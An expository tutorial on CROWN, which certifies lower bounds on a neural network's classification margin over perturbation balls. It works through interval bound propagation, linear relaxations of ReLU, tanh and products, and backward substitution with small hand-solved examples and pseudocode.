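# Certified lower bounds on classifier margins by backward linear bound propagation (CROWN)

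## The margin, the perturbation ball and what a certificate claims

CROWN is an algorithm for proving that no small change to a given input can alter the class that a neural network predicts for it. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presented it as a general framework for networks with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid or arctan activation functions, and reported that it took about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. Its descendant alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines the same kind of bound with a search, came first in the annual contest between verification tools described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

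Demand for such proofs dates from 2013, when researchers discovered adversarial examples, images that look unchanged to a person but that a network misclassifies. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) points out that many proposed defences held only until someone tried a stronger attack. A proof covers every attack of a stated size, including those nobody has invented yet.

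### The quantity to bound

A feed-forward classifier passes its input $x$ through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function to every entry:

$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(k)} = \sigma\big(W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + c^{(k)}\big).$$

A neuron's pre-activation is the value that enters its activation function. The ReLU, $\sigma(t) = \max(0, t)$, leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged (the neuron is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero (the neuron is "off"). The last layer applies no activation function, and its outputs $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$ are the logits, one per class. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

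The margin against a rival class is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of that rival. While the margin is positive, the rival cannot become the prediction. With ten classes, a certificate for the prediction has to cover all nine margins. Because the last layer is linear, subtracting the rival's row from the predicted class's row gives the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values plus a constant. A verifier can therefore treat each margin as the single output of a network whose last layer computes that sum.

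A "small change" is usually defined as one that stays within an $\ell_p$ ball, the set of all inputs whose $\ell_p$ distance from the given input $x_0$ is at most $\epsilon$. For $p = \infty$, the distance is the largest change to any one coordinate, so every pixel in an image may change by up to $\epsilon$ at once. For $p = 2$, it is Euclidean distance. For $p = 1$, it is the sum of the absolute changes, so a large change to one pixel means the others can change less. In two dimensions, these balls are a square, a disc and a diamond.

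The verification problem is then to find

$$m^* = \min_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_p \le \epsilon} \big( f_{\text{predicted}}(x) - f_{\text{rival}}(x) \big).$$

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, start from this minimisation, taken over all rivals together, and observe that a great deal of the work in the field consists of bounding it from below. A certified lower bound is a number proved to be no greater than the margin anywhere in the ball. If it is positive, so is $m^*$, and no input in the ball can push the rival ahead. If it is zero or negative, nothing follows: the network may be unsafe, or the bound may simply be too low. (One can also fix the requirement that the bound be positive and search for the largest $\epsilon$ that meets it, which gives a certified radius.)

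A certificate applies only to one network, one input $x_0$ and one perturbation ball. It is defined relative to the network's prediction at $x_0$, so an image that the network misclassifies can still have a valid certificate for the wrong label.

### An example small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, each between $-1$ and $1$. This square is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1 around $(0,0)$. The network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons:

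$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1), \quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),$$

$$y_1 = a_1 + a_2, \quad y_2 = a_1 - a_2, \quad b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1), \quad b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2),$$

with logits $f_1 = 4.75 - b_2$ and $f_2 = b_1$. At the centre every hidden value is zero, so $f_1 = 4.75$, $f_2 = 0$, and the network predicts class 1. The margin is $f_1 - f_2 = 4.75 - b_1 - b_2$.

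Since $a_1$ and $a_2$ are never negative, neither is $y_1$, and $b_1$ is just $a_1 + a_2$. Adding $b_2 = \max(0, a_1 - a_2)$ gives $b_1 + b_2 = a_1 + \max(a_1, a_2)$. The margin is therefore $4.75 - a_1 - \max(a_1, a_2)$, which is linear on each of four parts of the square:

| Part of the square | Margin | Smallest value | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | $4.75$ | 4.75 | throughout |
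| $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ | $4.75 - (x_1 - x_2)$ | 2.75 | $(1, -1)$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_2 \le 0$ | $4.75 - 2x_1$ | 2.75 | $x_1 = 1$, any $x_2$ from $-1$ to $0$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_2 \ge 0$ | $4.75 - 2(x_1 + x_2)$ | 0.75 | $(1, 1)$ |

The true minimum margin is 0.75, at $x = (1,1)$, where $a = (2, 0)$ and $b = (2, 2)$, so the network is safe on the whole square. With the same $\epsilon = 1$, the minimum would rise to about 1.92 on the $\ell_2$ disc and 2.75 on the $\ell_1$ diamond, because neither contains the corner $(1,1)$.

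### Why attacks cannot settle the question

An attack searches the ball for an input with a low margin. Any margin it finds is attained at an actual input in the ball, so it is an upper bound on the minimum $m^*$. If that margin is zero or negative, the rival class scores at least as high as the original class at that input, so the margin is not positive throughout the ball. If it is positive, the ball may still contain an input with a lower margin.

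The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), can miss the minimum even on the example network. It repeatedly moves the input in a direction that lowers the margin and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. Suppose it starts at $(0.5, -0.25)$. The margin there is $4.75 - 2x_1$, so the gradient has no component along $x_2$. The search moves right to $(1, -0.25)$ and stops with a margin of 2.75, which is 2 above the true minimum. If both first-layer neurons are off at the start, the gradient is zero and the search never moves. Every other start with negative $x_2$ ends on the lower half of the edge $x_1 = 1$, also with a margin of 2.75. From a random starting point, the attack misses the minimum five times out of eight. Restarts would easily fix this in two dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions the attack alone cannot show whether it has found the worst input. *Bridging Control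 with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that gradient descent typically finds only a local minimum.

The uncertainty is considerable on trained networks. In Salman and colleagues' experiments on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, the smallest successful perturbation that PGD found was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the size of the largest one that a certificate excluded. Neither number alone is enough to determine how much of that gap comes from weak attacks and how much from weak proofs.

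### Why not compute the minimum exactly

The table above is an exact solution, obtained by listing every linear piece. That approach does not scale, because a network with $n$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that we should not expect a general shortcut. It considers whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs. If the input constraint is the $\ell_\infty$ ball and the output constraint is "margin at most zero", the question is whether the rival class can at least tie somewhere in the ball. The paper claims that the general question is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

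Their argument translates a logical puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each demanding that at least one of three statements hold. Let inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false. For a clause with statements $q_1, q_2, q_3$, the expression

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is, and a single ReLU computes it. Summed over $n$ clauses, the output reaches $n$ exactly when every clause holds. Anyone who could decide quickly whether the network can output $n$ could solve the puzzle quickly.

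Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, identified flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them. Real inputs can be fractions, so Katz and colleagues added a component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. It computes $\max(0, \delta - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \delta)$ for a small $\delta$, and the constraint admits outputs between 0 and $\delta$. At $x = 0.5$ the output is 0, so the constraint allows an input that is far from both 0 and 1. The other half of the proof assumed without argument that a violating input always has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guessed the on-off state of each ReLU, since fixing those states leaves only a linear program, which a computer solves efficiently. They also strengthened the theorem by showing that the problem is already NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

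Approximate answers are also hard to compute. Weng and colleagues credit the NP-completeness result to earlier work and prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest successful $\ell_1$ perturbation within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, and that, under a standard complexity assumption, listing the linear pieces is essentially the best general method. The number of pieces can grow like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ for $\ell$ layers of at most $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, which is manageable for two inputs but not for one input per pixel.

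These are statements about the worst case, and trained networks need not be the worst case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers adversarially chosen networks with small random noise added to every weight and bias. It proves that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all such networks. This suggests that hardness does not depend solely on delicately balanced weights that never occur in practice, but the paper explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Early exact tools were still slow in practice. According to Weng and colleagues, Reluplex could need a few hours for one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons.

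### Sound, complete, incomplete

A verifier is sound if every ball it declares safe is safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always produces either a proof of safety or a violating input. Reluplex is both sound and complete. CROWN is sound but gives up completeness to run in polynomial time. The hardness results imply that a method that is sound, complete and runs in polynomial time on every ReLU network would show that P = NP.

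An "unsafe" verdict is also easier for an outsider to check than a "safe" one, because a single input can show that a network is unsafe, whereas safety is a claim about infinitely many inputs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies deciding safety as coNP-complete (the complement of an NP-complete problem) for the narrow, repeatedly applied networks it studies. Unless NP = coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

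The rules of the verification competition reflect the distinction. A correct verdict in either direction earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict costs 150. When two tools disagree, the organisers place the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, since it can exhibit the offending input. The penalty makes sense for certificates generally: a verifier that often answers "unknown" is still useful, whereas one that sometimes certifies an unsafe ball is not. (Soundness here assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform by default.)

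### Interval bound propagation

The simplest sound and incomplete method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which propagates the lower and upper limits of each input through the network one layer at a time. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights; the upper limit does the reverse. ReLU is a nondecreasing function, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits of its output. Each interval contains every value that its neuron can take over the ball, so the final bound is valid.

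On the example network the calculation runs as follows, with the true ranges for comparison:

| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $y_1 = a_1 + a_2$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $y_2 = a_1 - a_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $b_1$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $b_2$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| margin $= 4.75 - b_1 - b_2$ | $[-1.25, 4.75]$ | $[0.75, 4.75]$ |

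The certified lower bound is $4.75 - 4 - 2 = -1.25$, so IBP fails to certify the network even though it is safe. If the constant were 3.5 instead of 4.75, the bound would be $-2.5$ and the true minimum would be $-0.5$, so the network would be unsafe. A negative bound therefore doesn't show whether a network is safe.

The slack, the true minimum minus the certified lower bound, is 2. It comes from $y_1$, the first interval in the table that is not exact, whose upper limit is 4 when it should be 2. For $y_1$ to reach 4, both $a_1$ and $a_2$ would have to equal 2. But $a_1 = 2$ requires $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, which holds only at $x = (1, 1)$, and $a_2 = 2$ requires $x_1 - x_2 = 2$, which holds only at $x = (1, -1)$, so no input gives both. The intervals for $a_1$ and $a_2$ don't show which inputs produce their upper ends, so interval arithmetic has to allow both extremes to occur together. With the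 correct limit of 2 for $y_1$, the same procedure would have returned exactly 0.75.

This can happen in many more places in a deeper network, since every neuron in a layer depends on the same inputs. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the IBP bound "can be quite weak for general networks", although they found that suitable training can make it tight.

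For a network that has not had such training, we can get tighter bounds by keeping track of how each value depends on the input. Before the ReLUs are applied, the two first-layer values sum to $z_1 + z_2 = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$. The $x_2$ terms cancel, so the sum stays within $[-2, 2]$, whereas adding the two intervals gives $[-4, 4]$. A method that carries linear functions of the input through the network, instead of intervals, accounts for such cancellations automatically. The ReLUs make this difficult because they turn linear functions into piecewise linear ones.

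## Linear bounds on a single activation function

CROWN deals with the bend in the ReLU by replacing the exact function with two straight lines, one that never rises above it and one that never falls below it. The lines have to enclose the function only between the neuron's intermediate bounds $l$ and $u$, the limits within which its pre-activation provably stays over the ball. (CROWN obtains those limits by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.)

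A linear relaxation of an activation function $\sigma$ on $[l, u]$ is thus a choice of two slopes and two intercepts such that

$$s_L z + t_L \;\le\; \sigma(z) \;\le\; s_U z + t_U \qquad \text{for every } z \in [l, u].$$

The lines only need to bound the function within the interval, because no input in the ball takes the neuron outside it. A narrower interval therefore allows closer lines. Any pair that satisfies the inequality gives a sound bound on the margin, but a poor pair makes that bound looser. Interval bound propagation also fits this definition, using horizontal lines such as 0 and 2 for a ReLU whose input lies between $-2$ and $2$. Sloping lines keep some of the dependence on the input that horizontal lines lose.

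### The ReLU

If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is active throughout the ball and both lines equal $z$. If $u \le 0$, it is inactive throughout the ball and both lines equal 0. The relaxation is exact in either case, so the bounds for a ReLU network lose tightness only at unstable neurons, those with $l < 0 < u$.

For an unstable neuron the upper line is the chord from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$:

$$h_U(z) = \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

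To the left of zero, the ReLU is 0 and the chord is nonnegative. To the right, the chord exceeds the ReLU by $-l(u - z)/(u - l)$, which is also nonnegative because $l < 0$ and $z \le u$. No valid upper line is tighter, because any such line must be at least as high as the ReLU at both ends of the interval, and hence at least as high as the chord everywhere in between. The gap between the chord and the ReLU is largest at $z = 0$, where it equals $u|l|/(u + |l|)$.

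The lower line can be $\alpha z$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, because $\alpha z \le z$ when $z$ is positive and $\alpha z \le 0$ when $z$ is negative. Every other valid lower line lies on or below one of these lines on the whole interval $[l, u]$, so it cannot give a tighter bound. A valid lower line is at most 0 at $z = 0$, so if its slope is between 0 and 1, it lies on or below the line through the origin with the same slope. If its slope is greater than 1, it lies on or below the line $z$, because it is at most $u$ at $z = u$. If its slope is negative, it lies on or below the line 0, because it is at most 0 at $z = l$.

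The chord and the two extreme lower lines, 0 and $z$, enclose a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph on the interval. It is called the triangle relaxation, and Salman and colleagues trace it to a 2017 paper by Rüdiger Ehlers. A single lower line cannot match both lower edges of the triangle, so CROWN's region is always larger. Between $-2$ and $2$, the triangle has area 2, the region between the chord and any of the lines $\alpha z$ has area 4, and the rectangle of interval bound propagation has area 8. CROWN's region is looser than the triangle, but with one line on each side CROWN can substitute formulas layer by layer and needs no linear-programming solver.

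### Choosing the lower slope

The simplest rule gives the lower line the same slope as the chord, $\alpha = u/(u - l)$, so the region between the two lines on $[l, u]$ is a parallelogram. Weng and colleagues used this rule in Fast-Lin, and the verifiers DeepZ and Neurify also use it. When the two slopes agree at every neuron, the linear functions that bound the output from above and below have identical coefficients and differ only in their constants, so one set of matrix products is enough for both.

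CROWN instead minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. To the left of zero the ReLU is above the line by $-\alpha z$, and to the right by $(1 - \alpha)z$, so the area is

$$A(\alpha) = \int_l^0 (-\alpha z)\,dz + \int_0^u (1 - \alpha) z\,dz = \frac{\alpha\, l^2 + (1 - \alpha)\, u^2}{2}.$$

This is linear in $\alpha$, so an endpoint always attains the minimum: $\alpha = 1$ if $u > |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ if $u < |l|$. The minimum area is $\min(u, |l|)^2/2$. If the lower line has the same slope as the upper line, the area is $u|l|/2$, which is larger unless $u = |l|$. For example, when $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, minimizing the area gives $\alpha = 1$ and an area of 0.5, while the equal-slope line has $\alpha = 3/4$ and an area of 1.5.

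When $u = |l|$, every $\alpha$ gives the same area and the rule needs a tie-break. The one that Zhang and colleagues published sets $\alpha = 1$ whenever $u \ge |l|$. This matters for the example network, where both first-layer neurons have $l = -2$ and $u = 2$:

| Line | At $z = -2$ | At $z = 0$ | At $z = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Upper chord, $(z + 2)/2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lower line, $\alpha = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
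| Lower line, $\alpha = 1/2$ (equal slopes) | $-1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Lower line, $\alpha = 1$ (CROWN) | $-2$ | 0 | 2 |

CROWN's lower line is exact where the neuron is on, but it is 2 below the activation function at the lower end of the input interval, where the neuron is off. With $\alpha = 0$, the line would be exact where the neuron is off and too low where it is on.

Area is only a proxy for the quantity that matters in verification, the lower bound on the margin. Suppose the margin is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, with $z$ between $-1$ and $3$. Its true minimum is 0. The area rule's line, $z$, gives a bound of $-1$, the equal-slope line gives $-0.75$, and the line 0 gives 0, even though it has the largest area. If the margin is instead $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z$, the true minimum is again 0, but the area rule's line gives 0 and the line 0 gives $-3$. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network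 uses the neuron's output, which the area rule ignores because it chooses the slope from $l$ and $u$ alone.

Every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is sound, so a verifier can also leave it as a free parameter. According to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026), CROWN fixes the slope by a heuristic, while its successor alpha-CROWN optimises it for the bound being computed.

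On trained networks, the area rule certifies larger radii on average than equal slopes. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 100 test images per dataset, each with a randomly chosen rival class. The area rule raised the average certified radius by 19 to 21%, depending on the norm, on a four-layer network for handwritten digits, and by 26% on a seven-layer network for small photographs. It took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin because the upper and lower functions no longer share their coefficients.

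### Where the relaxations came from

Several papers from 2018 and 2019 derived these lines in different ways. In a 2018 paper on training provably robust networks, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter began with the linear program that puts a triangle at every unstable neuron. They then took its dual, a companion problem in which any feasible choice of variables gives a lower bound on the original minimum. According to Salman and colleagues, Wong and Kolter's rule for choosing those variables amounts to substituting backwards through the network with the chord above and a line $\alpha z$ below. With equal slopes, the result is Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues derived in the same year directly from the inequalities for the ReLU. With the slope chosen by area, it is CROWN, also from 2018. CROWN extended Fast-Lin by allowing the two lines to have different slopes, chosen separately for each neuron,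 and by handling activation functions other than the ReLU.

Gagandeep Singh and colleagues came from program analysis, where abstract interpretation tracks a simplified description of all the values a program could hold. Their DeepZ (2018) uses the equal-slope relaxation, and their DeepPoly (2019) allows different slopes and chooses them adaptively. Salman and colleagues report that, after translating the notation, DeepZ gives numerically the same bounds as Fast-Lin, and DeepPoly the same as CROWN. Singh and colleagues had already noted that each pair has the same precision. LeCates and Wu treat "CROWN" and "DeepPoly" as names for the same analysis.

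For ReLU networks, this means the two methods bound each neuron with the same lines and combine them in the same way, so they agree in exact arithmetic. However, DeepPoly and DeepZ also account for floating-point rounding during the computation, which Salman and colleagues count among their distinguishing features. The area rule also leaves the slope undetermined when $u = |l|$, so two programs that follow it could return different bounds in that case.

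### Tanh and sigmoid

The tanh and the sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, are S-shaped. They are convex (curve upwards) for negative $z$ and concave (curve downwards) for positive $z$. Zhang and colleagues use chords and tangents as the bounding lines, depending on where the interval lies.

If $l \ge 0$, the function is concave on the whole interval. A concave function lies above its chords and below its tangents, so the lower line is the chord between the endpoints and the upper line is the tangent at any point $d$ in $[l, u]$. If $u \le 0$, the function is convex, so the chord is the upper line and the tangent at any $d$ in the interval is a valid lower line. Like $\alpha$ for the ReLU, $d$ can be chosen freely within its range. Minimizing the area between the line and the function would put $d$ at the midpoint, because the area under a straight line is the interval's width times the line's height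 at the midpoint, and a valid upper line cannot be below the function there.

An interval that contains zero needs more care, since neither a chord nor an arbitrary tangent is safe. For the upper line, fix one end at the left endpoint $(l, \sigma(l))$ and tilt the line until it just touches the curve at some $d \ge 0$. The touching point satisfies

$$\frac{\sigma(d) - \sigma(l)}{d - l} = \sigma'(d),$$

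which equates the slope of the line from the left endpoint to the slope of the curve at $d$. As $d$ moves right from zero, the slope of that connecting line rises until it reaches the touching point and falls afterwards. The touching line is therefore the steepest of all the lines that join the left endpoint to the curve, and the curve cannot rise above it. If the touching point lies beyond $u$, the steepest connecting line within the interval is the chord to $u$, and that is the upper line instead. The lower line is the mirror image: it passes through the right endpoint and touches the curve at some $d \le 0$, or is the chord if that point lies to the left of $l$.

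The equation has no convenient closed solution, so Zhang and colleagues find $d$ by binary search. Before the touching point the curve is steeper than the connecting line, and after it the line is steeper. Comparing the two slopes at the middle of the remaining range therefore shows which half to keep. For tanh between $-2$ and $2$ the search for the upper line begins on $[0, 2]$:

| $d$ tried | Slope of the connecting line | Slope of the curve | Half to keep |
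|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.420 | left |
| 0.5 | 0.570 | 0.786 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.582 | 0.597 | right |
| 0.875 | 0.580 | 0.505 | left |

It converges to $d \approx 0.77$, which gives an upper line of about $0.58z + 0.20$ and, by symmetry, a lower line of about $0.58z - 0.20$. These lines are 0.4 apart throughout, whereas the horizontal lines of interval bound propagation, at about $\pm 0.96$, are 1.93 apart.

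A finite search narrows $d$ only to a small range, and the program has to use the correct end of it. If it draws the line through the left endpoint with the slope of the curve at $d$, it should use the smaller $d$, because the larger one makes the slope slightly too shallow and the line dips below the curve near the touching point. If it draws the tangent at $d$ instead, it should use the larger $d$.

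The same method works for arctan, which has the same shape as tanh, and Li and colleagues use the same three cases for sine between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Zhang and colleagues found that tanh and arctan networks took 16 to 25% longer to certify than ReLU networks of the same size on small photographs, and 28 to 40% longer on handwritten digits.

### Quadratic bounds

The CROWN paper also allows parabolas in place of lines. For example, $z(z + 2)/4$ is a valid lower bound for a ReLU on $[-2, 2]$. It equals the ReLU at $-2$, $0$ and $2$, and is never more than 0.25 below it. Every line $\alpha z$ differs from the ReLU by at least 1 somewhere on this interval.

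Minimising a weighted sum of parabolas is difficult because some open upwards and some downwards, so the sum is in general not convex and a search can get stuck in a local minimum that is not a valid lower bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a parabola only where it keeps the sum convex and a straight line elsewhere, then minimise the sum by projected gradient descent. In a network with one hidden layer, the sum is a function of the input, and they can minimise it over the ball directly. In a deeper network, it is a quadratic function of an earlier layer's activations, and they propose to minimise it over the known limits on those activations. Using only lines avoids the problem because a weighted sum of linear functions is linear, so the substitution can continue to the input. The paper tests parabolas only on networks with one hidden layer, where they were among the methods with the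 largest certified radii.

### Products and attention

Some networks multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The relaxation of $xy$ then consists of two planes over a rectangle, with $x$ in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$. They follow from the signs of simple factors. Neither $x - l_x$ nor $y - l_y$ is negative, so their product is not negative, and multiplying it out gives

$$xy \;\ge\; l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y.$$

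The product $(u_x - x)(u_y - y) \ge 0$ gives a second lower plane, $u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y$. The mixed products $(u_x - x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$ and $(x - l_x)(u_y - y) \ge 0$ give two upper planes:

$$xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y, \qquad xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

These four planes are the McCormick envelopes, which Li and colleagues describe as the optimal linear relaxations of a product. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower plane, and the same holds for the upper planes, so the choice of bound again has a free parameter. At the centre of the rectangle, each plane differs from the true product by a quarter of the rectangle's area.

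The planes treat $x$ and $y$ as independent. If both are the same variable, between $-1$ and $1$, their product is a square and never negative, but the best lower bound from averaging the two lower planes is $-1$. A verifier does better by treating the square as a function of one variable, bounded above by a chord and below by a tangent.

A Transformer, the architecture of most language models, needs such products in its attention layers. For each pair of positions in the text, an attention layer multiplies two vectors computed from the input to obtain a score. The softmax function turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for one position into positive weights that sum to 1,

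$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}},$$

and the layer then multiplies these weights by further vectors that also depend on the input. A linear relaxation of the whole layer therefore has to cover products, exponentials and a division. Li and colleagues list all of these, and softmax itself, among the operators that alpha-beta-CROWN supports.

The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number are both convex, so each lies between a tangent and a chord. The reciprocal can be bounded only if the denominator's lower limit is above zero. A tangent to the exponential is negative more than one unit to the left of the point where it touches, so a poorly chosen tangent can violate this condition. The interval limit $e^{l}$ avoids the problem because it is always positive.

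The form of the formula also affects the bound. If two scores each range over $[-1, 1]$, interval arithmetic on the fraction above gives an upper bound of 3.69 on the weight, because it treats the two occurrences of $e^{s_1}$ as independent and lets the one in the numerator be large while the one in the denominator is small. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_1}$ gives $1/(1 + e^{s_2 - s_1})$. Each score now occurs only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range, from 0.12 to 0.88.

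## Backward substitution from the margin to the input

Each pair of lines bounds a single neuron, but a certificate needs a bound on the margin, which depends on all the neurons. CROWN combines the lines by working backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. Replacing each value with one of its two lines bounds the margin by a weighted sum of that layer's pre-activations, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's values. Repeating this step back to the first layer gives a bound that is a linear function of the input.

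### The recursion

Let the network have $m$ layers, the last of them linear, and write $v^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + c^{(k)}$ for the pre-activations of layer $k$, so that $h^{(k)} = \sigma(v^{(k)})$. The margin against one rival class is

$$g(x) = A^{(m-1)} h^{(m-1)}(x) + d^{(m-1)}.$$

Here $A^{(m-1)}$ is the predicted class's row of the last weight matrix minus the rival's row, and $d^{(m-1)}$ is the difference between their biases.

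Suppose the substitution has reached layer $k$ with a coefficient row $A^{(k)}$ and a constant $d^{(k)}$. Each neuron $i$ in that layer has a lower line and an upper line, and the sign of its coefficient determines which one to use:

$$(s_i, t_i) = \begin{cases} \text{slope and intercept of the lower line} & \text{if } A^{(k)}_i \ge 0, \\ \text{slope and intercept of the upper line} & \text{if } A^{(k)}_i < 0. \end{cases}$$

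With a positive coefficient, underestimating the neuron's value underestimates the sum. With a negative coefficient, it takes an overestimate of the value to do so. The chosen slopes turn coefficients on activations into coefficients on pre-activations, $B_i = A^{(k)}_i s_i$. The layer's weights and biases then carry these to the layer before:

$$A^{(k-1)} = B\, W^{(k)}, \qquad d^{(k-1)} = d^{(k)} + \sum_i A^{(k)}_i t_i + B\, c^{(k)}.$$

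The step for $k = 1$ leaves $A^{(0)} x + d^{(0)}$, whose minimum over an $\ell_p$ ball has a closed form. On the example's square, the minimum occurs where each input is $-1$ if its coefficient is positive and $1$ if it is negative.

The sign rule is easy to get backwards. In *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides by CROWN's first author (Zhang, 2021), one slide on computing a lower bound assigns the upper line to non-negative coefficients, which would bound the margin from above.

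Zhang and colleagues write each line as $\alpha(z + \beta)$ instead of $sz + t$. The two forms are equivalent unless the slope is zero. In that case, $\alpha(z+\beta)$ is zero for any finite $\beta$, so it cannot represent a horizontal line at a nonzero height. For slopes close to zero, they recommend computing the product $\alpha\beta$ directly to avoid numerical problems.

### Why the result is a lower bound

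The proof is by induction from the output to the input. The claim is that for every $k$ from $m-1$ down to $0$, and every $x$ in the ball,

$$g(x) \ge A^{(k)} h^{(k)}(x) + d^{(k)}.$$

For $k = m-1$ this is an equality, by the definition of the margin. Now suppose it holds for some $k \ge 1$, and take any $x$ in the ball. Each pre-activation $v^{(k)}_i$ then lies between its limits $l$ and $u$, where the two lines enclose $\sigma$. Multiplying the lower line's inequality by a non-negative $A^{(k)}_i$ preserves its direction, and multiplying the upper line's inequality by a negative $A^{(k)}_i$ reverses it. Either way,

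$$A^{(k)}_i\, \sigma\big(v^{(k)}_i\big) \ge A^{(k)}_i \big(s_i v^{(k)}_i + t_i\big).$$

Summing over the neurons and inserting the definition of $v^{(k)}$ gives

$$A^{(k)} h^{(k)} + d^{(k)} \;\ge\; B\big(W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + c^{(k)}\big) + \sum_i A^{(k)}_i t_i + d^{(k)} \;=\; A^{(k-1)} h^{(k-1)} + d^{(k-1)}.$$

The claim therefore holds for $k-1$ too. At $k = 0$, this gives $g(x) \ge A^{(0)}x + d^{(0)}$ for every $x$ in the ball, so the minimum of the right-hand side over the ball is a certified lower bound.

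The argument does not depend on the activation function being a ReLU or on the slopes being positive. Zhang and colleagues assume non-negative slopes only to simplify the presentation. Substituting the weights and biases is exact, so the bound can drop below the margin only where a line replaces an activation function.

### Limits for the hidden neurons

The proof requires valid limits $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, which CROWN computes with the same procedure. Like the margin, a hidden pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, so a backward run can start from the neuron's row of weights instead of the margin's row. This run gives the lower limit. Running the procedure on the negated row and flipping the sign of the result gives the upper limit.

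The order matters because a run that starts in layer $k$ needs the lines of all earlier layers. In the first layer there is nothing to replace: the pre-activations are linear in the input, so their limits are exact. Those limits fix the first layer's lines, which give limits for the second layer, and so on up to the margin. In pseudocode:

```
LOWER(A, d, k):                      # bounds A·h(k) + d from below
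    while k ≥ 1:
        for each neuron i in layer k:
            if A[i] ≥ 0:  s[i], t[i] ← lower line of neuron i
            else:         s[i], t[i] ← upper line of neuron i
            B[i] ← A[i] · s[i]
        d ← d + Σ A[i]·t[i] + B·c(k)
        A ← B · W(k)
        k ← k − 1
    return the minimum of A·x + d over the ball

CROWN(predicted, rival):
    for k = 1, ..., m−1:
        for each neuron i in layer k:
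            l ←  LOWER( row i of W(k),  c(k)[i], k−1)
            u ← −LOWER(−row i of W(k), −c(k)[i], k−1)
            choose the two lines of neuron i from l and u
    A ← row of W(m) for predicted − row for rival
    d ← c(m)[predicted] − c(m)[rival]
    return LOWER(A, d, m−1)
```

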